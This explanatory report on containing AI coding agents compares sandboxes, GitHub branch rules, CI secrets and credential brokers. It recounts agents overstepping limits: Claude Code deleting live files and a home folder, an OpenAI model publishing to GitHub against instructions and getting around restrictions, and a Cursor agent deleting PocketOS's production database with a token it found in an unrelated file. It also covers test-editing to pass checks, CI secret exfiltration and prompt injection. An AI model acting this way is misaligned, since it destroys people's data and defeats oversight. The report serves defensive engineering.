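The last column matters more than the ranking suggests. If a developer gives a virtual machine write access to the live project folder, the agent can erase that folder as easily as it could without the virtual machine. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* similarly warns that when Codex's own sandbox is off, a malicious project in a container can send out anything inside the container, including the Codex login.

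No sandbox is certain to contain an agent, and in 2026 agents under test got out of environments that were supposed to be isolated. In everyday work, though, it is probably more likely that the developer has put too much inside the sandbox or hasn't turned it on.

Developers often share a folder or add a credential so that the agent can do useful work. Hosted services have begun to handle these credentials more carefully. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside. Docker's sandboxes, which are small virtual machines, can similarly keep the agent's sign-in on the host. They run Cursor's agent without approval prompts by default, which is defensible only because the sandbox limits what the agent can reach.

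### What the products allow by default

The table compares the sandboxes in three local products with the one in Codex cloud, OpenAI's hosted version of Codex. The Claude Code row applies only after the developer turns the sandbox on.

| Product | Writable by default | Network by default | When a command needs more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, local | The workspace and temporary folders, except `.git` and Codex's settings | Off | Codex asks the user, or a reviewer model if the user has chosen one |
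| Claude Code, local | The working folder, a temporary folder and any added folders, except hooks and sensitive settings | No domains allowed at first | The agent may retry outside the sandbox, and the permission mode determines who approves |
| Cursor, local | The workspace and temporary folders, except hooks and sensitive settings | Blocked until the user's settings open it | In Auto-review mode, a classifier allows the command, sends the agent back or asks the user |
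| Codex cloud | Files in a container that OpenAI manages | On during setup, then off while the agent works | The user enables internet access for that environment |

The largest difference, which the table doesn't show, is that Codex applies its local sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode, whereas Claude Code's sandbox is off until somebody turns it on. Even then, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless it is configured to exit instead. On Windows, Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run natively, so the developer has to use WSL2 (which runs Linux inside Windows), a container or a virtual machine. OpenAI built its own Windows sandbox, which starts commands with reduced permissions that also apply to the programs they launch, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*.

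Codex cloud goes furthest in separating setup from the agent's work. During setup, the environment can go online, install packages and use secrets the user has configured. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts. This works well for the tax bug, because the fix needs packages but no stored secrets. It is less suitable for a dependency upgrade, where the agent may have to try a few packages before it knows which ones it needs.

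Every product needs a way to handle legitimate commands that the sandbox blocks, and this can weaken the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code's manual mode, the developer sees a prompt before the command runs unsandboxed. In auto mode, a second model decides. In bypass mode, Claude Code can retry the command outside the sandbox without anyone's approval, and the network list also stops applying unless the user has made it strict. A rule that allows `curl` commands, which fetch or send data over the internet, also allows unsandboxed retries of them without a prompt. A developer who wrote that rule to avoid interruptions may not realise it has this effect.

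Cursor has documented a similar shortcut, in which commands on the user's allowlist skip the sandbox and run immediately. In the Auto-review process reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), other shell commands run in the sandbox when possible, and those that need wider access go to the classifier. Claude Code lets a developer disable retries outside the sandbox. This seems the better setting for unattended work, because a failed command usually does less harm than an unsandboxed one.

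Giving a command access to one more folder or domain is safer than running it outside the sandbox, but the added folder can expose too much. OpenAI's published settings from its own use of Codex forbid full-access mode and require approval for unfamiliar domains, but they also make the entire `~/development` folder writable. If a developer keeps every project there, an agent working on one can delete all the others.

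Sandboxes appear to reduce interruptions. Haugland's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a post for Cursor, reports that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. This is the vendor's figure for its own product. Fewer interruptions give developers a reason to keep the sandbox on, but the figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented.

### How 48,218 files disappeared in 103 seconds

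In September 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Code had deleted most of a working project on a Windows computer. The developer had asked for 11 repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* says the developer told the agent to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh required rebuilding a test copy called the mirror, and the agent began by clearing out the old one.

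Volny.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that the old mirror held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 directory junctions, which look like folders but lead to other folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led back to the live project. The agent wrote a Python script to delete the mirror, with a safeguard against following symbolic links, another kind of pointer. Windows distinguishes junctions from symbolic links, so the safeguard missed the junctions.

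Suppose the junction `mirror\prices` led to `live\prices`. A request to delete `mirror\prices\monday.csv` would pass the script's check, because the path begins with the name of the test folder, but Windows would follow the junction and delete `live\prices\monday.csv`. The script needed to check the actual location of each file.

The script removed 55,550 files, or about 540 a second. All but the 7,332 in the mirror were live. It also deleted the parts of the local Git repository that stored the project's contents and history. Git's index, which lists tracked files, survived with 7,221 paths, but the data needed to restore those files was gone. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer, but by then there was little anyone could do.

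All these figures come from one Reddit post that has since been removed. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* called the file deletion alleged, and later press accounts don't independently confirm it. The mechanism is credible, however, because programmers had documented it years earlier. R0b0t1 (2021), in *os.walk and other directory traversal does not handle recursive mounts on Windows*, reported related behaviour in Python's standard tool for walking through folders, and the maintainers closed the report as a duplicate of another report that the tool always followed junctions. Coene (2022), in *Ant doesn't detect windows junctions as symlinks*, showed a clean-up job in Ant, an older build tool, deleting a file through a junction even with link-following turned off.

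Given that history, better instructions look like a weak remedy. The developer had already told the agent to leave the live files alone, and the agent had tried to guard against links. A person reviewing the script might well have found the safeguard reassuring. Junctions are not exotic either, since ordinary Windows users outside a sandbox can create them and point them at any folder (Microsoft, 2025).

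The script could delete the live files only because it had permission to, presumably from the developer's own Windows account. To clear the mirror, it needed delete access only to the mirror. A sandbox that granted only that access and checked each file's real location would have let the script remove the 7,332 old files but blocked the first deletion that went through a junction. According to Anthropic, Seatbelt on macOS checks the real location, but the script ran on Windows, where Claude Code doesn't sandbox commands.

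The developer could have used Claude Code's sandbox in WSL2, or a container or virtual machine that held a copy of the project and no path to the live one. The agent's starting folder would have mattered as much as the tool. If the agent had started in a parent folder that held both the mirror and the live project, the sandbox would have allowed every deletion, because commands may usually write anywhere in the workspace. Even Codex's read-only rule for `.git` might not have saved the Git history, because OpenAI describes the rule as covering a `.git` at the top of a writable folder, and the live project's would have been further down. Cursor and Claude Code protect only the hooks and a few settings inside `.git`, so neither would have saved the stored history.

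### The home-folder deletion of December 2025

An earlier deletion on a Mac was simpler. @IT reports that a user had asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old repository, and that the agent ran a delete command covering the user's entire home folder. The losses included the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Willison (2025) reproduced the command, which Claude found afterwards in the user's log:

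`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names are ordinary project folders. The fourth, `~/`, is shorthand for the user's home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes whatever it can without a confirmation prompt.

Docker describes a related case from November 2025, in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named `~`. When it tried to remove that folder, the shell expanded `~` to the home folder's path before running the delete command.

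In the December case, the dangerous path was visible in the command, so a rule that checks the command text could have caught it. Claude Code now has such a rule. An `rm` command that the harness recognises as aimed at a critical path still goes through the normal permission checks, even in the mode that runs sandboxed commands without prompts. That rule would not have helped in September, when a Python script did the deleting and the paths looked harmless.

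A sandbox would have helped in both cases, but only partly in December. The kernel would have blocked the deletion of the keychain, the documents and everything else outside the workspace. But `rm` continues after an error, and most projects are inside the home folder, so the command would probably have reached the writable project folder and erased it. Because a sandbox doesn't protect the workspace itself, the developer still needs a copy of it somewhere else.

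A sandbox doesn't protect someone who has turned it off. In the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user blamed the loss of a small folder outside the project on a clean-up request made with full access on. Another reported losing about 240 GB, including the contents of a Downloads folder he had moved to a second drive. These are users' own accounts, and the second doesn't establish which restrictions were in force.

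### A valid token still works inside a sandbox

The sandbox protects the developer's computer, but an agent can do damage elsewhere without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. Suppose the shop keeps its product photos in cloud storage, and the developer asks a sandboxed agent why some of them don't load. The agent has to list the stored files, so the developer adds the cloud provider's domain to the allowed list and leaves a token where commands can use it.

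The agent finds two storage areas with similar names, decides that one is an old duplicate, and sends a request to delete it. The kernel doesn't block the request because it changes no local file, and the proxy lets it through because the hostname is allowed. The provider then deletes the photos because the token is valid and has permission to delete. A container or a virtual machine with the same token and the same allowed domain would not have prevented the deletion.

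Hiding the token wouldn't have saved the photos either. Claude Code can give commands a placeholder instead of a real credential, and its proxy substitutes the real one when a request goes to an approved host. This protects well against theft. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reasoning that credentials which never enter a sandbox can't leak from it. But the proxy supplies the real token for a deletion just as it does for a harmless listing, because it isn't designed to assess whether a request is wise.

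If the developer removed the provider's domain from the list or withheld the token, the agent couldn't investigate at all. A token that can list files but not delete them would let it investigate, provided the cloud account offers one. The cloud provider has to enforce that limit, since nothing on the developer's machine can distinguish a mistaken deletion from an intended one.

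## Letting an agent propose code changes but not merge them

Like a cloud provider, a repository host such as GitHub can enforce limits on its own servers. It can accept a branch that an agent pushes but refuse to let the agent merge it. The agent can then write the whole fix for the shop's tax bug while somebody else decides whether customers get it.

### Seven repository rights

People often speak of "write access" to a repository as if it were one permission, but it can cover most of these seven rights.

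| Right | What it allows | For the tax fix |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Copying the files and their history | Needed |
| Push to a branch | Publishing commits to the shared copy | Needed, on one branch |
| Open a pull request | Asking for checks and a review | Useful |
| Edit workflow files | Changing the jobs that CI runs | Not needed |
| Approve | Supplying a review that the rules require | Withhold |
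| Merge | Putting the change into the main version | Withhold |
| Change settings | Altering the rules, adding collaborators | Withhold |

In a company that deploys every merge automatically, the right to merge is also the right to change production.

Choosing the right GitHub access token isn't enough to let an agent propose changes but not merge them, so the main branch needs rules as well. Permission to write a repository's contents covers both pushing and merging, and permission to write pull requests covers both opening them and approving other people's. Workflow files have a separate permission because CI may run an edited workflow from the agent's branch before anyone has reviewed it, possibly with access to stored secrets.

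### How the rules fit together

Branch protection is a set of conditions that the host applies to the branches a team names. Suppose the shop protects its main version, `main`, and gives the agent its own account, which can write to the repository but can't change its settings. The tax fix then goes like this:

1. The agent pushes its commits to a new branch. No rule covers that branch, so GitHub accepts them. A push straight to `main` would fail.
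2. The agent opens a pull request, and CI runs the required checks, which are the jobs that must pass before a merge.
3. GitHub looks up the changed files in a list of code owners, the people or teams responsible for each part of the code, and asks the billing team for a review. The shop has made the owners' approval compulsory. Otherwise GitHub would only request it.
4. A billing engineer approves the change and merges it.

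Leaving out one of these rules can make the others ineffective. If the shop required only passing checks, the agent could make a failing tax test pass by editing it to expect the tax twice. If the test files have an owner whose approval is required, that person has to approve the edit. The agent can't avoid this by removing the owner in the same pull request, because GitHub reads the list of owners from the branch that will receive the change.

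The agent's separate account also matters, because GitHub would treat anything the agent did under the developer's login as the developer's own action. The agent could then approve a colleague's pull request. If the developer were an administrator, the agent might also be able to bypass branch protection rules and merge changes, because some of those rules exempt administrators by default.

However, a separate account for the agent could let developers approve changes they requested themselves. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but the agent is the author of the pull requests it opens. A developer could request, approve and merge a change with no one else involved, and the record would still show a separate author and reviewer.

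Limited evidence suggests that naming code owners changes how people review code. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) compared trends before and after 222 repositories adopted code-owner files, and in most of them the owners took part in more reviews afterwards. The immediate effects varied between projects. Over time, merge times and review effort fell relative to their earlier trends, possibly because changes reached the right reviewer sooner or because people reviewed them less carefully.

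### GitHub's hosted agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent has much of this arrangement built in. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that does all its coding on GitHub instead of on the developer's computer. As of June 2026, the company's page on the agent's risks listed most of the limits.

The agent can push to only one branch. For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. If someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent gets write access to that pull request's branch, which may contain a colleague's work. The agent can't run `git push` or other git commands directly, and the repository's branch protection and required checks apply to it.

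The agent can't approve or merge a pull request, or mark its own draft as ready for review. The person who asked it to create the pull request can't approve it either. This closes the loophole described above if the repository requires at least one approval, but if it requires none, the requester can apparently merge the agent's work without anyone else seeing it. GitHub's wording may also leave a gap when a colleague asks the agent to add code to someone else's pull request. The colleague didn't ask the agent to create that pull request, so they might still be able to approve it.

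By default, CI jobs don't run on Copilot coding agent's code until someone with write access has looked at it and clicked a button. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub treats the agent like an outside contributor to an open-source project because the jobs may have access to tokens and secrets. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off this requirement. GitHub concedes that it delays test results, and a team whose CI jobs have no access to valuable secrets might reasonably do without it.

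The documentation is less clear about which repositories the agent can read. In June 2025, GitHub said the agent could read only the repository it was working in. The June 2026 risks page says that the agent has access to code and other sensitive information and that a firewall restricts its internet access, but it doesn't say which repositories the agent can read. Administrators can also connect the agent to MCP servers, which may give it access to data outside that repository. An organisation with sensitive private repositories should test the single-repository limit before relying on it.

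Only people with write access can start the agent, and GitHub hides everyone else's comments from it. By default, the agent scans its own code for security vulnerabilities and leaked secrets before it finishes. Each commit names Copilot as the author and the requester as co-author, and links to the session log.

Customers can also run the agent on a schedule or in response to events. Its pull requests then count as the work of whoever set up the automation, so that person can't approve them. One automation can trigger another, but a person still has to approve the CI jobs before they run.

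Claude Code's cloud sessions get a similar result through a proxy that holds the user's GitHub token. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that this proxy checks, for instance, that the agent pushes only to the configured branch. Because the token is the user's, GitHub presumably records the pull request as the user's, so the ordinary ban on approving one's own work would apply without a special rule. CI would then normally start at once, as it does for any colleague's code. Copilot's separate identity, however, makes it easier to tell afterwards which commits came from an agent.

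### How changes get past the rules

GitHub can merge a pull request automatically as soon as it meets the branch's conditions. This is fairly safe if one condition is a person's approval of the final version. If the only condition is passing tests, the agent in effect merges its own code. An approval can also remain valid after the code changes. Suppose an engineer approves the agent's fix at noon, the agent pushes another commit at 12:05, and the pull request merges when the tests pass, including the commit nobody reviewed. GitHub can cancel an approval when new commits arrive, but the team has to turn that setting on.

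An agent that can't merge can still destroy work by force-pushing or deleting branches. A force-push replaces a shared branch's history instead of adding to it, so a colleague's commits can disappear from the branch. GitHub blocks both actions on protected branches by default, but most teams protect only `main` and perhaps a release branch, which leaves unfinished work on other branches exposed. The agents in Anthropic's incident log that deleted shared branches had misread an instruction, and an agent limited to its own branch couldn't have deleted them. The commits often survive on somebody's laptop, so recovery is usually easier than after the local deletions described earlier, but it still depends on someone having a recent copy.

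Rules on the shop's repository also don't apply to other repositories. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed in July that an internal model had posted work to a public GitHub repository. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit them as a pull request. The model followed the contest's instructions and got around restrictions meant to block outside access.

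OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries cited it. The company paused internal access to the model because of this and similar incidents. It restored limited access after adding a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it.

Opening a pull request is usually more cautious than merging, but in this case the pull request was the problem because it published the work, and closing it couldn't reverse that. The leaked material was a training technique, but it could have been a customer's private code. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually propose a change to a public repository, so the agent itself has to be restricted, with a credential that works only on named repositories and an effective network boundary. OpenAI's boundary failed, but this is the company's own account of one model, so it doesn't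 show how often such incidents happen.

### Whether anyone reads the code

Branch rules can require an approval before a merge, but they can't ensure that the reviewer reads the change. The most detailed evidence on this from inside a company is in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

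To estimate the effect of AI, the study compared each developer's output before and after they first used Cursor or Claude Code, relative to colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise came from changes across the whole company, and the study's main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46.

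The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Among only the pull requests that a person reviewed, it fell from 44% to less than a third. Late in the period, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

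AI-labelled pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. The extra volume of pull requests seems to have reduced scrutiny of all code, including code people wrote themselves.

Damage is hard to find in the data. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-authored change, but new features increased by about the same amount. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss production incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. Perhaps much of the human review that disappeared had been catching very little. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it set no limits on spending on AI tools and its developers chose when to start using AI.

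Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) reports that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without review by either a person or an agent as teams went from low to high AI use. This is a relative increase, and the report doesn't give the starting level. A team that had merged 10% of its changes unreviewed, for example, would now merge about 13% that way.

The report uses two years of data from 22,000 developers at customers of Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering work. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, and includes only statistically significant correlations. Anything else that changed between those quarters could account for the difference.

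Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Faros says monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%, which would imply that the number of pull requests fell by more than half. Yet merges per developer rose by 16.2%. The figures may come from different groups of companies, so they shouldn't be combined. Fewer than 1% of the pull requests came from agents that started work without a person prompting them, so the report mostly describes developers using AI tools under their own names.

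*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared an existing collection of AI-assisted pull requests from popular open-source repositories with human-only ones from the same repositories and period. Among merged pull requests, 79.0% of those a person had written with an agent had no comment or review from any other person, compared with 19.8% of human-only ones.

Contributors who had no earlier code in the project got the least scrutiny when they used AI. About 80% of their merged AI-assisted pull requests had no explicit review according to the paper's abstract, but the figure is 86.8% (11,817 of 13,618) according to the counts in the paper. These merged in about four hours on average, against nearly four days for human-only work by similar contributors. Strangers can't usually merge into a popular project, so some of these people presumably had write access and merged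 their own changes. In other cases a maintainer may have read the code and merged it without writing anything, which would also count as no review in the study. Gao and colleagues suggest that the tasks may have been easy, but they didn't test this.

By contrast, only 1.3% of pull requests from an agent's own account closed without a comment or review from a person. That seems a strong argument for separate agent accounts, though part of the difference comes from how the study counted. It ignored comments by a pull request's creator. When the creator is a bot, the developer who gave it the task counts as an outside reviewer, so the developer's instructions to the agent could count as review. Projects also merged only 55.3% of these pull requests, so the extra attention may have had some effect.

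*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-authored pull requests and found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Agents alone reviewed another 22.6%, and people visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%. Its sample probably overlaps heavily with the one in *On Autopilot?*, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Practice seems to have improved. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, among repositories with pull requests from agents, the share that merged every one without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects that skipped some reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes, which seems to reflect a choice based on risk. That choice is slightly worrying if the project relies on those tests to check the next change.

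*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller gap in the repositories of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. AI-assisted pull requests were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely than others to get a review from another person. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request.

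When people do review agents' code, they don't seem to approve it automatically. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents and found that pull requests from four of them drew more comments than human ones, although all five agents' pull requests merged faster on average. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-authored change when they were still unsure about it. These answers are self-reported, and reviewers may behave differently when they have many pull requests waiting.

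None of these studies measures how many serious faults human reviewers catch in agents' code, which a team would most like to know before relying on human review. They do show that teams often skip review when nothing enforces it. Faros recommends deciding which parts of the code need a human reviewer, an AI reviewer or both, and then enforcing that decision in the tools. He and colleagues similarly advise choosing in advance which pull requests may skip human review. The shop could require the billing team's approval for any change that affects tax, and automatically merge spelling corrections in the help pages.

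### More code and more delivered software

If review is the bottleneck, letting agents merge their own work might deliver more software. The researchers who studied the company with 802 developers couldn't test this, because they could count merged pull requests but had no records of what was released to customers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured both the code and the releases produced by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users today may be using AI privately. After developers had adopted autocomplete, local agents and remote agents, lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level. Commits were up by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

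The paper explains this with a model in which each stage of the work combines the output of the stage before with human effort. It estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort at the next stage. If the two inputs have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), the output of a stage is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

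$X$ is the code coming in, $H$ is the human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code without adding human effort raises the output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

The estimates come mainly from public repositories and leave out most software that companies write for internal use. A GitHub release is also an imperfect measure of delivery, since a team that updates its website ten times a day may never publish one. In Faros's data, teams made about 11% fewer deployments per week at high AI use than at low, but only about a tenth of the data covered deployments. Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces. New apps had generally become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four.

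Permission to merge would remove one wait, but someone would still have to decide what to build, test it with customers and release it. The agent would also be merging changes without the human review they were waiting for. That may be worthwhile for a typo in the documentation. But if the agent's fix for the tax bug were wrong, merging it an hour sooner would mean another hour of orders to correct.

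## Build pipelines and the credentials an agent can find

The agent fixing the shop's tax bug can't merge its branch, but pushing the branch may start CI jobs that run the new code, and some of those jobs may hold credentials that nobody gave the agent. The agent may also find a credential in a forgotten file on the laptop. Either way, it can gain access that isn't listed in its permissions.

### How a CI job gets its secrets

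Suppose the shop publishes part of its checkout code as a package on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The job that publishes it needs an npm token, so an administrator saves one in the repository's settings on GitHub. From then on:

1. A workflow file in the repository lists the job's commands and names the secrets they need.
2. Some event starts the job, such as a push, a new pull request, or a person or program asking GitHub to run it.
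3. GitHub copies the code onto a temporary machine and passes in the secrets that the workflow file names, often as environment variables.
4. The commands run, and they can use any secret they received.

GitHub also issues each job a temporary token for the repository. The job can use it, for example, to post a comment, or to push a branch if the token's permissions allow that.

An agent that can edit a workflow may be able to use the workflow's secrets. GitHub won't display the saved npm token to anyone, and it blanks the token out of the job's log, but neither protection helps if someone changes what the job does. If an agent edits the workflow file on its own branch to add a command that uses the token, and the job runs on that branch, GitHub supplies the real value.

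An agent that can't edit workflow files can still change what the pipeline runs, because those files mostly call scripts and tests stored elsewhere in the repository, which the agent can normally edit. Suppose the shop gave its test job the npm token because it was easier to give every job the same secrets. An agent trying to find out why a test fails might save the job's environment variables to a file and attach the file to the build. The log's masking doesn't apply to attached files, so anyone who could download the file would have the token.

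The right to start a job can be as powerful as access to its credentials. If the publishing job lets the caller choose a branch, an agent that can push a branch and start the job can publish its own unreviewed code without seeing the npm token or having permission to merge. The usual remedy is to keep secrets out of every job that runs unreviewed code and to let the publishing job run only on the main branch.

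### The Nx compromise

In August 2025, an attacker exploited rights much like these in Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects with about six million installs a week. No coding agent caused the compromise, but an agent might well hold the same permissions. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, names three settings that made it possible:

- A job that checked pull request titles ran with the repository's own permissions, even when a stranger had opened the pull request. It also handled the title unsafely, so text in the title could run as a command.
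- The job's temporary token could write to the repository. GitHub had made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023 but hadn't changed existing ones.
- Other programs could start the publishing job through GitHub's API, and that job received a long-lived npm token.

The attacker used the first job's token to get altered code into the publishing job, took the npm token, and published malicious versions of several Nx packages. These packages searched the computers of people who installed them and posted what they found in public GitHub repositories. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that they looked for GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and used AI command-line tools, including Claude and Gemini, to help with the search. If a developer had given such a tool blanket permissions, any program that could start the tool in effect had them too.

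Nx had branch rules like those described earlier. Fluid Attacks (2025), which reproduces the official security advisory, notes that branch protection would have stopped the job's token from writing to the main branch. Strumpflohner says every pull request also needed a code owner's approval. The attacker did not need to merge anything, because the publishing job would run on an unprotected branch.

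Nx had already removed the unsafe job from its main branch. According to the advisory, the team believes the attacker's pull request targeted an outdated branch that still contained it. After the fix, GitHub Security Lab still found copies on two other branches, though they were less dangerous by then because publishing required a second login factor. A team that fixes a workflow has to fix it on every branch where it can still run.

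Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise* says the malicious releases appeared over about two hours, npm removed them two hours later, and Nx revoked the stolen token an hour after that. That timeline would have given the attackers a working publishing token for about five hours. In Strumpflohner's account, the team revoked the token before npm finished removing the packages, so the true figure may be lower.

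Nx then stopped storing an npm token and switched to npm's trusted publishing. When the publishing job runs, GitHub signs a statement identifying the job's repository and workflow. npm lets the job publish if the statement matches the publisher on record for the package.

Trusted publishing alone might not have stopped the attack, since the attacker had managed to run Nx's real publishing workflow. Nx therefore also requires a person to approve each release with a second factor, and to approve CI runs for every outside contributor. Nx can no longer release automatically, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for a package with millions of installs but might not be for a team that publishes an internal package twenty times a day.

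Nx's genuine packages carried a signed record of the job that built them. The malicious ones didn't, which is how the team recognised them. But npm installed the unsigned packages anyway, so the missing signature didn't protect anyone who downloaded them. Nx has since added its own check in places where its tools run the latest version of Nx.

### Untrusted text, a credential and a way out

The Nx compromise needed three things: text from a stranger, a valuable credential, and a way to use it or send data out. A coding agent can easily combine them in one session. If a team runs an agent in CI to sort new bug reports, anyone who can file a report can give the model text, and the job's token and internet connection provide the other two. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) mentions researchers who tricked a GitHub agent into leaking private repository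 data in July 2026.

Removing one of the three is enough to prevent this kind of hijacking, and the easiest one to remove depends on the job. The agent that sorts bug reports has to read strangers' text, so its token should allow little more than labeling them. The publishing job needs a credential and a connection to npm, so it should run only reviewed code. A local agent routinely reads packages, error messages and web pages, so keeping untrusted text away from it isn't realistic. It is more practical to limit its credentials and the network addresses it can reach.

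An agent can do damage by mistake, without malicious text, if it has a credential that permits the damage and a connection to the service that accepts the credential. In April 2026, an agent with both deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company. There is no sign that anyone had fed it malicious text. Even a company that never expects an attack therefore has to decide how its agents get credentials.

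### Five ways to supply a credential

A company can combine most of these approaches.

| Approach | What it prevents | What it leaves possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived token | Only what its scope rules out | Use by anyone who finds it, until somebody revokes it | Almost nothing at first, then the work of tracking and replacing it |
| Short-lived token for each job | Later use of a stolen or forgotten copy | Misuse while the job runs | Setup with each provider, and renewal during long tasks |
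| Read-only or resource-limited token | Changes, or access to other projects | Leaks of whatever it can read, mistakes within its limits | More tokens to manage, and delays when the limits are wrong |
| Separate identity for the agent | Automatic use of the developer's own access | Anything the agent's own role allows | Another account to set up, review and perhaps pay for |
| Broker that keeps the secret | Copying or leaking the secret | Any harmful request that the broker forwards | Another program to run and protect |

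Short-lived tokens reduce the time during which a credential can be misused. If the shop's publishing job runs for ten minutes a day, it needs the npm token for about 61 hours a year, or 0.7% of the time. A stored token also remains valid for the other 99.3%, when it is useful only to someone who shouldn't have it. But expiry doesn't prevent mistakes made while the token is valid, and a destructive request takes seconds.

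Narrowing a token's scope protects against mistakes as well as theft, but only if it rules out the harmful action. An agent or thief with a read-only token for customer records can't delete them but can still leak every one, and one with a token that allows writing to a single project can still erase that project.

ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, a blog post that also promotes the company's own controls, advises that an agent's permissions shouldn't exceed those of the person deploying it. This barely limits an agent deployed by a founder or administrator, who can usually delete everything. A separate account for the agent starts with no access, so someone has to choose each permission. It also lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the developer, and identify the agent's requests in the provider's log. Much of this benefit is lost if an administrator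 copies their own role to the new account.

A broker holds the credential outside the agent's environment. The agent asks for an operation, and the broker adds the credential and sends the request on. Claude Code's credential proxy is a simple version, which wouldn't have saved the shop's product photos. A stricter broker would also check the operation. For example, it could accept requests to add a web domain and reject everything else, even though the token allows far more.

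Some services make the operation harder to check. Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, receives all requests to its GraphQL API at a single web address. Only the body of a request shows whether it adds a domain or deletes a database, so the broker has to interpret the body rather than filter by address alone.

If a provider doesn't offer narrow scopes, the personal blog Rentier Digital suggests switching providers or, failing that, using a credential proxy, replacing tokens often or issuing short-lived ones. Of these fallbacks, only a proxy that checks operations would help with a mistake, because a new token with the same scope allows the same actions as the old one. For a small team, a separate account with a read-only token is probably the best place to start, and a broker makes sense once the provider's own limits are too coarse.

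### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives this sequence:

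1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a Railway token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway's API accepted the token and didn't ask for confirmation.
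5. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume's backups disappeared with it.

The most recent backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. His newest customers had no account in the restored database, but the payment company was still billing them.

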